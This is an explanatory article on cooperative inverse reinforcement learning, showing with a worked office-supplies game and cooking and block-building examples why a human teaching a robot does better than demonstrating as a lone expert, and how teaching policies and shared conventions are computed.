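# Why expert demonstration is suboptimal in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

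## What is the game, and what does it mean to demonstrate as an expert?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and a robot working together, in the form of a two-player game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what is being rewarded. "Robot" in this literature means any artificial agent, with or without a body. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Many researchers now call the model an assistance game, and recent papers still build on it, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026).

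"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) also shows that performing a task as well as one can, as though nobody were learning from it, is in general not the best policy for a person teaching by example.

### Making coffee in front of a robot

Suppose a person wants a robot to make her coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that simply making a cup as efficiently as possible while the robot watches is a poor way to teach it. A better lesson might include explaining the steps, showing the robot where the backup supplies are, and telling it what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup itself and get it wrong.

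Their target is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a way of learning what someone wants by watching what she does. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and higher numbers are better. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. IRL starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour maximises, or nearly maximises. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) surveys IRL alongside behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's behaviour directly. One attraction of IRL is that a robot with the reward function can work out a new policy when the environment changes (Ramachandran and Amir, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement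 Learning*, 2007).

Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, so behaviour rarely determines the reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell identified this as a key difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections to solving value alignment with IRL, where the robot watches people, infers their reward function and then acts on it. The first is that the robot shouldn't adopt the human's reward function as its own. If it did, watching her drink coffee every morning would teach it to want coffee itself, when it ought to want her to have some. This is easy to fix. The robot's objective should be to maximize the human's reward, and learning should make it better at pursuing that objective without changing it.

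The other, more fundamental objection is that IRL assumes the behaviour it observes accomplishes the task efficiently, which excludes explaining, showing and most of what people do when they teach. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) attribute this problem to two implicit assumptions that CIRL drops: that the robot is a passive observer, and that the human acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn.

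### The parts of the game

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. In an example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make office supplies, and the robot does not know whether the human prefers paperclips or staples.

| Part | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and the round number |
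| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock and the round number rises by one |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ; only the human sees the true one | Any number from 0 to 1 |
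| R | The shared reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip plus 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior, a distribution over starting states and θ | Every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1, so both rounds count in full |

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. T then determines the next state.

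The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on the size of the rewards. In the office game, a visible score would reveal θ immediately, since 90 staples earn exactly 90(1 − θ). In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' version, the assistant sees the reward after each round, but the human's preference can change between rounds.

The table includes no separate reward for teaching, so the human's only reason to teach is the shared reward. A cooking game from Malik and colleagues shows how this works. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), but she can't directly tell the robot which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both score 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. If she wants soup and starts with meat, which both recipes need, the robot may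 guess wrong and add a second unit of bread. If she starts with tomatoes, the robot can rule out the sandwich. Because they share the score, she has a reason to choose the revealing ingredient, and the robot has a reason to pay attention to her choice.

This separates CIRL from earlier work on optimal teaching, where the goal is to maximise the learner's progress. In CIRL, a lesson is worth only the reward it later brings in, so it is a mistake to give up a lot of reward to teach something that will add little.

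### Best responses, joint optima and the robot's belief

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected reward given the other player's policy. A jointly optimal pair is a human policy and a robot policy that together earn the highest expected reward. The policies in a jointly optimal pair are best responses to each other, but two policies can be best responses to each other and still be a bad pair. For example, a human might be able to signal by pressing buttons without losing any reward, but always press the same one, whatever she wants. The robot can do no better than ignore the buttons, and once it ignores them, she gains nothing by pressing a different one.

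The jointly optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from playing with a real person, who has made no such agreement, and leave that coordination problem to later work. There may be several equally good pairs, and players who each pick half of a different one can fail badly.

A jointly optimal pair is easier to find in CIRL than in the general problem of planning for several players who hold different information, because the only private information in CIRL is θ. Algorithms for the general problem need doubly exponential time. In CIRL, a hypothetical coordinator could plan for both players by using only public information and, at each step, giving the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator faces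 a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent planning problem under partial observation, in which each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every policy pair in the game has a counterpart in this problem with the same total reward.

An optimal robot therefore does not need to remember the whole history. It needs only the current state and its belief, which is its probability distribution over θ given what the human has done so far. How the robot updates this belief matters for everything about teaching. To update it from an action, the robot needs to know how likely the human was to take that action under each θ, and this depends on her policy. Lazarski and Fisac stress that the update depends on her entire policy as well as on the action the robot observed.

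### The learning phase and the deployment phase

In apprenticeship learning, a human demonstrates a sample task and a robot then does a similar task on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a turn-based CIRL game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot both act, and the robot can learn from what she does. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. The office game is about as small as such a game can be. The human makes her two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes its batch.

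The deployment phase is simpler to analyse because the robot receives no more evidence about θ and only has to act well under the belief it already has. In this phase, the robot provably does best by acting as if θ were equal to the mean of that belief.

The proof extends an argument by Ramachandran and Amir. A fixed policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, and the weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a policy's expected total over all the candidate reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The policy that is best for the average reward therefore has the highest expected total. This result is about the mean reward, but the mean θ gives the same answer when reward is linear in θ, as it is in the office game.

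Suppose a human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After it sees the human make two staples, its belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, a batch of 90 staples is worth 75, a mixed batch 50, and a batch of 90 paperclips 15, so the robot makes staples. More generally, it makes staples when the mean is below 4/9, paperclips when the mean is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

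A robot that acts on the mean of θ can choose differently from one that acts on the most likely value. Suppose a robot gives probability 0.52 to θ = 0 (only staples matter) and 0.48 to θ = 1 (only paperclips matter). If it acts on the more likely value and makes 90 staples, it earns 46.8 on average. If it acts on the mean, which is 0.48, it makes the mixed batch and earns 50 whichever value is true.

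### Demonstration by expert

What the robot learns depends on how the human behaves in the learning phase, and most methods assume that she behaves as an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the demonstration-by-expert (DBE) assumption. In the apprenticeship game, a human satisfies it if she greedily maximises immediate reward on her turn, giving no weight to how her action affects the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fisac call her the "solipsistic human expert". In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the demonstration runs over many steps, and the expert maximises reward over the whole demonstration. She still ignores the deployment phase, so "expert" refers to her skill at the task, not her skill as a teacher.

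In the office game, the human earns 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each, and 2θ for two paperclips. Under the DBE policy, she makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, where all three options tie. Her demonstration is ambiguous in the way Ng and Russell described, because someone who barely prefers staples (θ = 0.49) makes the same choice as someone who has little use for paperclips (θ = 0.1).

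Real people make mistakes, and much of the work on IRL allows for them. A common model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward the human can expect after taking that action and β measures how reliably she picks good actions. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that she acts at random when β = 0 and that her behaviour approaches the exact expert's as β grows without limit. In the office game with θ = 0.4, the human's options are worth 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and she makes two staples, the best option, about 40 percent of the time if β = 1 and about 87 percent of the time if β = 10.

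In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the same idea to whole paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The assumption looks reasonable there, since a driver carrying a passenger has little reason to pick streets for a learner's benefit.

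Noise can make a demonstration more informative. An exact expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.49. A noisy expert with β = 10 almost always does so at 0.1 but only about 40 percent of the time at 0.49, so two staples are now evidence for the lower value. Even so, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class these models as variations of DBE. The probabilities of the human's actions depend on the state, θ and the task reward, but not on the robot's belief, so the human's errors are not attempts to inform the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls such a person, noisy or not, a literal human, and a robot that assumes it is watching one a literal robot.

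Once the human's policy is fixed in this way, the robot can treat her as part of the environment, and it knows how her actions depend on θ. Its best response during the learning phase is to use Bayesian IRL to compute its belief about θ from her actions, assuming she chose them as an expert or a noisy expert would. During deployment, it acts as if θ were the mean of that belief. In the office game, a robot that sees a DBE human make two staples believes that θ is uniform between 0 and 1/2. The mean is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 67.5. The same two staples from the human with three bands of preference gave a mean of 1/6, because she would have made one of each at θ = 0.4.

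Many IRL methods settle on a single reward function, so they only approximate this best response. Even the exact best response is optimal only if the human behaves as the robot assumes. The 2016 paper also proves that in some games, an expert facing a robot that responds this way should not keep acting as an expert.

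## Why is acting as an expert not the human's best policy?

The proof follows a chain of two best responses. It begins with the expert (DBE) policy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as πᴱ. The robot's best response to it, br(πᴱ), is the policy of a literal robot. The human then gets to respond to that robot. If an expert demonstration were always the best thing to show a robot that expects one, her best response would be πᴱ again. According to Theorem 3 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, there are apprenticeship games in which it is something else:

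br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

In a jointly optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other, because the players share a reward and any gain for one is a gain for both. So if an expert can get more reward by departing from πᴱ, she and the literal robot are not a jointly optimal pair. She must do strictly better, because being able to switch to an equally good policy doesn't make the current one suboptimal. In the office-supplies game, the expert does strictly better by departing from πᴱ.

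### The office game in full

Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A robot that interprets the human's choice literally infers from two of one item that she prefers that item, and from one of each that θ is exactly 1/2. At that value, a mixed batch is worth 50, while 90 of either item are worth only 45. The total reward for each of the human's options is the value of her own items plus the value of the robot's batch.

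| The human makes | Robot's mean θ | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1/4 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1/2 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 3/4 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

In effect, making two staples, one of each or two paperclips leads to 92 staples, 51 of each or 92 paperclips. One of each is at least as good as two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. Her best response is therefore to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. In the rest of the range she does what an expert would do. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation gives this argument as the full proof of the theorem.

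In the paper's example, θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples to paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes a mixed batch worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

The same comparison at other values shows where teaching stops being worthwhile. Each row compares one of each with two staples.

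| θ | Reward given up now | Change in the robot's batch | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −4.0 | −4.20 |
| 0.445 | 0.11 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.46 | 0.08 | +1.4 | +1.32 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | +4.1 | +4.08 |

The band sits around 1/2 because someone who is nearly indifferent between staples and paperclips loses almost nothing by making one of each to teach the robot. She also has the most to lose from being mistaken for someone with a strong preference, because the robot would then make 90 of one item. At θ = 0.40, by contrast, she does want the 90 staples, and an expert demonstration gets them for her.

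At θ = 0.445, the robot's best batch would be the mixed one, by a margin of 0.05. But requesting it would reduce the reward from the human's own work by 0.11, so she makes two staples and accepts a slightly worse batch from the robot. She teaches the robot only when this improves its batch by more than the reward she gives up.

### What the lesson is worth on average

The theorem needs only a single game in which the expert can do better, so its proof does not require an average gain, but we can calculate one from the totals. An expert facing the literal robot earns 92(1 − θ) when θ is below 1/2 and 92θ when it is above, which averages exactly 69 over all θ. The gain from teaching is zero at the edges of the band and rises in a straight line to 5 at the middle. Averaged over all θ, the gain is 25/92, or about 0.27, so the teaching human earns about 69.27 on average.

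If the robot knew θ from the start, the human could act as an expert without worrying about what the robot learned, and the robot would make the mixed batch whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9. That would earn about 69.28. Teaching recovers 45/46 of the difference between this figure and the expert's 69. Nearly all of the remaining 1/46 is the reward the human gives up to teach.

The average gain of 0.27 on 69 is only about 0.4 percent. About 89 percent of possible humans gain nothing, because the expert action is already their best one. The rest, who are inside the band, gain 2.5 on average. The example is good evidence that an expert can do better, but we can infer little from it about how much better she could do in a larger task.

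The robot's replies must also be the best ones given the human's new policy. She now makes two staples only when θ is below 41/92, so a robot that knew her policy would estimate a mean θ of about 0.22 after seeing two staples, and would still make 90 staples. After seeing one of each, its belief would be spread evenly across the band, with a mean of 1/2, and it would still make the mixed batch. After seeing two paperclips, its mean would be about 0.78, and it would still make a batch of paperclips. The robot has no reason to change its replies, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

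The two policies are also jointly optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed all of the game's equilibria, and this human policy is part of the best one. In any case, no other pair could do much better, since even a robot that knew θ would add less than 0.01.

The office game is unusual in that the human gets the whole benefit of teaching even though the robot still believes it is watching an expert. Nobody has to tell the robot that she has started to teach, because it would act the same way if it knew.

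### An action the expert almost never takes

A weak point in the proof is that it depends on what the robot does when it sees one of each. Under the expert policy, the human makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero when θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule does not determine what the robot should believe after an event of probability zero.

The robot has two natural ways to interpret the action. It can treat the action as a sign that θ = 1/2, or it can decide that the action makes no sense for an expert and keep its prior, which also has a mean of 1/2. Either way, it makes 50 of each.

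A stricter reader could object that a best response is any policy that earns the most on average, and that the robot's reply to a demonstration the expert never gives cannot affect that average. A robot that answered one of each with 90 staples would then also be a best response to the expert. Facing that robot, the human would have no reason to make one of each, so the expert policy would be a best response too. An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues complained that the supplementary proof of Theorem 3 was not mathematically sound, but gave no reason, so it is unclear whether this was the problem the reviewer saw.

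Even under the strict reading, the expert and the literal robot are not jointly optimal. An expert almost never shows the robot one of each, so however the robot would respond to that, the pair earns 69 on average, while the teaching pair earns 69.27.

Adding a little noise to the expert the robot expects removes the problem. With β = 1, for example, the expert often picks an action that is not quite the best. Every action then has a positive probability at every θ, so Bayes' rule always applies. This expert is as likely to make one of each at θ = 0.4 as at θ = 0.6, and the same holds for any two values equally far from 1/2. The robot's mean for θ after seeing one of each is therefore 1/2, and its only best reply is the mixed batch. After seeing two staples, its mean is about 0.35, which is low enough that its best reply is still 90 staples. The robot's three replies are the same as before,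 and so is the range of θ in which the human should make one of each.

Hadfield-Menell restates the theorem for a noisy expert, although the printed proof uses an exact one. For a noisy expert, the inequality alone is almost trivial, because a human choosing her best response would at least stop making mistakes. The band is more interesting, because there she should avoid an action that even a flawless expert would take.

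The teaching human also leaves the robot with a slightly wrong belief. At θ = 0.49 she makes one of each, and the literal robot concludes that θ = 0.5. This estimate is off by 0.01, but it still leads the robot to make the mixed batch, which is the right one. If she had made two staples, the robot would have put θ at 0.25 and made the wrong batch. The shared reward depends on what the robot makes, so an error in its estimate lowers the reward only if it changes the batch.

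### When an expert loses nothing

Theorem 3 is an existence claim, so one game is enough to prove it. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that IRL is "generally a suboptimal approach to apprenticeship learning", "generally" can only mean that IRL is not always optimal. It is optimal in many games, including some made by slightly changing the office game.

The size of the robot's mixed batch matters most. If the robot can make m of each item, the total when the human makes one of each is at most 1 + m. At θ = 1/2, where the case for making one of each is strongest, either expert action leads to a total of 46. Making one of each is therefore better only if m is more than 45. If m is 45 or less, no value of θ makes it better, and an expert demonstration is the human's best choice. The robot then never has a reason to prefer the mixed batch, so it only needs to know which item she likes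 more, which an expert demonstration shows.

The range of θ in which she should make one of each widens quickly once the robot can make more than 45 of each. If it can make 60 of each, the range runs from about 0.34 to 0.66, and the average gain is about 2.45, up from 0.27 at 50 of each.

Raising the stakes of the demonstration has a weaker effect. Suppose the human made 200 items instead of two, either all of one kind or 100 of each, while the robot's options stayed the same. Making 100 of each to teach the robot would then sacrifice a lot of value for anyone with a clear preference. At θ = 1/2, it would still sacrifice nothing and improve the robot's batch by 5. The band of θ in which teaching is worthwhile would shrink to between about 0.483 and 0.517. However much the demonstration itself matters, teaching remains worthwhile for a human who is close enough to indifferent.

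Another reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the counterexample works only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In a game this short, it does. Suppose the human could also choose among 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. An expert would make whichever was best for her θ, and the robot could copy her and be right every time. The same holds whenever each player acts once, with the same options and the same rewards, because the expert's demonstration then shows the robot exactly what to do and she has nothing more to teach it.

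Expert demonstration stops being the best policy when the robot has to do more than repeat what it saw. In the paper's navigation experiment, the human steers the same robot that later moves on its own, so both have the same moves available. An expert drives to the most rewarding spot and stays there, which leaves the robot knowing little about the rest of the map. Sharing a body therefore does not guarantee that the demonstration gives the robot the information it needs to make its later choices.

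Checking whether the expert wants to change her policy can miss a loss. Suppose the robot could make 70 of each item. After seeing an expert make two staples, it would expect 67.5 from a batch of 90 staples and 70 from a mixed batch, so it would make the mixed batch. It would do the same after two paperclips or one of each. Since nothing the human does changes the robot's choice, she can't do better than acting as an expert, and the two policies are best responses to each other. Together they earn 71.5 on average.

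The human and the robot could do better if both changed their policies at once. The human could make two of one item only when she strongly prefers it, and one of each when θ is between about 0.23 and 0.77. Two of the same item would then be strong enough evidence for the robot to respond by making 90 of that item. This pair of policies earns about 75.8. But neither player has a reason to change alone, because each change helps only if the other player also changes.

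Hadfield-Menell proves the general point with a different game, in which a robot watches a human demonstration on terrain without lava and must later choose between a map with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to be one of two types, who differ only in that one likes lava exactly as much as the other dislikes it. Several routes through the demonstration are equally good for both types. An expert who picks among them at random reveals nothing about lava, so the robot can only guess which map to choose, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the human and the robot both understood one route to mean "I like lava" and another to mean "I don't", the robot would always choose correctly. In this game the human loses no reward by teaching, since an expert could also have taken any route she might use as a signal.

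## How are teaching policies found, and how much do they gain?

The office game has three human actions and three robot actions, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could find the human's best policy by checking every possibility. That doesn't work for a person steering a robot across a map, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. For larger tasks they use an approximation, which applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

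### Teaching a robot that expects an expert

A feature is a number that describes a state, such as closeness to a landmark, and θ holds one weight for each feature. A feature count is the sum of a feature's values over every step of a route. Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A literal robot can therefore do what it infers the human wants by matching the feature counts of her demonstration, so she should demonstrate the counts she wants it to reproduce.

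The approximation has her choose the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature counts of the route, and φ_θ is the average counts the robot would expect from someone with her true θ. The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration. The second penalizes the squared distance between φ(τ) and φ_θ, and η sets its weight. At η = 0 she is an expert demonstrator. The ideal penalty would be the robot's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with a robot that knew θ from the start. Regret takes a lot of computation, so the formula uses the squared distance instead.

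Suppose a map has two good spots, A worth 1 per step and B worth 0.9, and the demonstration lasts ten steps. An expert spends all ten at A and earns 10 (ignoring travel). The robot expects some noise, and would predict that someone with these preferences spends six steps at A and four at B. With η = 0.025, the rule has the demonstrator spend seven steps at A and three at B. She earns 9.7, giving up 0.3 to show the robot that B is good too.

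Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a grid. The human steered the robot from the middle of the map, then the robot restarted from a random square and moved on its own. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point and fading with distance from it. They drew 500 random values of θ and used the same values for the expert and the teaching human. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL throughout.

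The teaching human did better on all three measures: the robot's regret, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviours those rewards predict. The F statistics were all above 962, with p below .0001, so chance can't explain the differences. But the F statistics don't measure how much reward teaching adds, because a small, consistent benefit over 500 paired trials can also produce a large F. On the last two measures, the advantage was bigger with 3 features than with 10, probably because three weights are easier to teach.

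The humans in this experiment were simulated by programs given the exact value of θ and the robot's method for interpreting each route. A real teacher would have to guess that method. The experiment is evidence of what a well-informed teacher can gain when the robot interprets routes as expert demonstrations.

A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be, using the maximum-entropy IRL parameter λ, which plays the same role as β. At λ = 0, the robot expects random behaviour whatever the human wants, so it learns nothing from her route. When λ is very large, it expects a perfect route, and many values of θ share the same perfect route, so she has no way to show the robot which value is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. A robot that expects moderate noise predicts different average feature counts for different preferences, so she can convey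 her preferences by choosing a route that matches the counts predicted for them.

Another way to find teaching demonstrations is to ignore the reward given up while demonstrating and look for the smallest set that determines the reward function. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. Set cover has fast approximate solutions, so their method is efficient. They also built an IRL algorithm that learns more from such demonstrations than a standard one does. This changes the learner as well as the teacher, which the 2016 approximation does not do.

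### Planning for both players at once

Malik and colleagues compute the human's best action inside the robot's planning step. Planning runs backwards from the end of the game, so each candidate robot plan already specifies the robot's response to every human action. The human knows θ, so for each θ the algorithm can calculate how much reward each of her actions would earn under that plan and keep the best one. The older coordinator method had to search over all the rules she could use to choose an action based on θ. With four recipes and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules, or 1,024 combinations once the robot's four actions are included. The new method chooses only among the robot's four actions and still finds an optimal pair of policies. In a test with two ingredients and three recipes, it cut the computing time from about 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method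 ran out of memory.

The resulting policies are sometimes odd. In the game where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, the robot starts by preparing meat. A literal human who wants soup picks any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread, so seeing her pick bread raises the probability of a sandwich only from 50 to 60 percent. In the jointly optimal pair of policies, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here it signals that she wants a sandwich, because the robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup.

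Malik and colleagues say the human waits because adding any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. But the wait is partly a convention, because adding bread would have worked just as well if the robot took only tomatoes as a sign of soup, and they could still have finished the sandwich on the next step.

A larger version with three ingredients and four recipes separates the human's contribution from the robot's. The table shows how often the human and robot made the right meal when the human was rational and the robot expected her to be rational.

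| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching human | 100% | 100% |
| Literal human | 74% | 70% |

In this task, nearly all of the gain comes from the human's teaching. When she teaches, even a robot that expects a lone expert gets the recipe right every time, much as in the office game. Having the robot expect teaching helps very little if she doesn't teach.

The one exception was a literal robot that expected a noisy human, with which the rational teaching human succeeded only 75 percent of the time. Expecting some noise had helped on the grid. It probably hurt in the cooking game because a robot that allows for mistakes can't treat one telling ingredient as proof, as a robot that expects no mistakes can, and the game is short, which leaves little time to resolve the doubt.

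*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two robots see the same human actions but only one works out her goal, because they interpret the actions differently. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both meals need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but salad also needs spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. On her second turn the human waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal, so it can't rule out that she is leaving the spinach for it to add, and it never works out that she wants soup.

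In simulations with four recipes and a fairly reliable but imperfect human (β = 5), a teaching human and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97 percent of the time, against 46 percent for a literal pair. With perfectly rational humans the figures were 100 and 71 percent, and with very erratic ones (β = 1) they were 29 and 24 percent, so the gain was largest when the human made occasional mistakes. Both players changed between the two conditions, so the 51-point gap can't be credited to the robot's interpretation alone.

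The human can teach without the robot's cooperation if one of her actions already leads a literal robot to the right conclusion, as with tomatoes. Sometimes no such action exists, and then the robot seems to need to expect teaching.

### When no demonstration can correct a literal robot

Lazarski and Fisac work through a case with four building blocks, two of which are already stacked one on top of the other. The human adds one block, then the robot adds the last. The human wants a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. The robot thinks she may want an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

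Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the low shape. An expert who wants the low shape always places her block at the side. An expert who wants the L can start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. If the robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the low shape a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

The robot can't become more confident than this, however rational it believes the human to be. If b is below 1/3, this limit is below 1/2. With b = 0.2, for example, the limit is 1/3, so the robot completes the L by placing the last block on top. If she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and puts the last block at the side. Either way it builds the L, and she scores 0 instead of 2.

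A pragmatic robot infers the right shape by modeling how a person would deal with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who wants the L has two equally good places for her block, but only a block on top proves to the literal robot that she wants the L. A block at the side leaves some doubt and makes a mistake more likely, so she should choose the top. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can therefore infer that the human wants the low shape, and it puts the next block beside the first. The human doesn't have to change what she does to send this signal, because someone who wants the low shape would have used the side anyway.

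This works however small b is, but the proof assumes that the human is perfectly rational. How much this assumption matters depends on how often the imagined literal robot errs. With b = 0.2 and a human with β = 10, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape to about 95 percent if the literal robot chooses its own actions with β = 1. If the literal robot uses β = 5 instead, it makes so few mistakes that someone who wants the L has little reason to avoid the side, and the belief reaches only about 33 percent. The pragmatic robot then builds the L as well. A designer can choose the lower value, as Lazarski and Fisac do in their example, but the person using the robot has to reason in roughly the same way.

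They prove that one round of this reasoning gives a jointly optimal pair in what they call action-separable games. A game is action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions:

- Someone teaching a literal robot would never choose the same action for two different goals.
- For every goal, the teaching action still allows the pair to earn as much as they would if the robot had known the goal all along.

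A computer can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The office game fails both. Three actions can't distinguish every θ between 0 and 1, and making one of each gives the human less immediate reward than the best action unless θ is exactly 1/2.

For games too large to solve jointly, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, modeled how people behave, partly by imitating recorded players, and trained an assistant to respond to that model as well as possible. They did not look for a teaching policy. Because the human model is fixed, only the assistant has to choose a policy, and the two players never have to agree on what an action means. The task was to help build a house in a game based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. In simulation,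 the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179.

### Agreeing on a code

When both players choose, several codes may work equally or almost equally well. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who asks for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. Pressing the button of the other colour works perfectly if both players use that code, though matching the colours seems natural.

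The office game has a reversed code too. Suppose the robot answers two paperclips with 90 staples, two staples with 90 paperclips, and one of each with the mixed batch. The human then earns 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ by making paperclips, 2 + 88θ by making staples, and 51 by making one of each. Her best response is to make paperclips when θ is below 39/88, staples when it is above 49/88, and one of each in between. The robot's replies are also the best ones given her policy, so neither player gains by changing alone. Averaged over θ, this pair earns

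2 × (90 × 39/88 − 44 × (39/88)²) + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 68.3

That is less than the 69 an expert and a literal robot earn together, so the pair does worse than if the human had not tried to teach.

A mismatch lowers the total much more. If the human uses the ordinary teaching policy and the robot uses the reversed code, they average about 24.8. If the human acted as an expert and the robot ignored her and always made the mixed batch, the total would be 51.5.

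Language models also adopt conflicting codes. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested pairs of models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell the other which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5 and is the best choice for strangers with no agreed code. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", though it noted that neither meaning was inherently better, while GPT-5.2 thought "light on = dog" was the natural convention. Pairs of different models often scored well below 5. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't solve the problem, and GPT-5.2 became less likely to choose to reveal the animal.

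One remedy is for both players to start their reasoning from the same place. Lazarski and Fisac start it from an expert acting alone. In the office game, this leads to the ordinary code, because an expert who wants staples makes staples. DBE can therefore help two players choose a code even when it poorly describes what the human eventually does.

Players can also learn a code from experience, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show in a repeated game with changing preferences and visible rewards. The human's algorithm plans for both players but carries out only her half of the plan. The assistant learns which reply has brought the best rewards after each of her actions. She rarely changes her policy, to give the assistant time to adapt.

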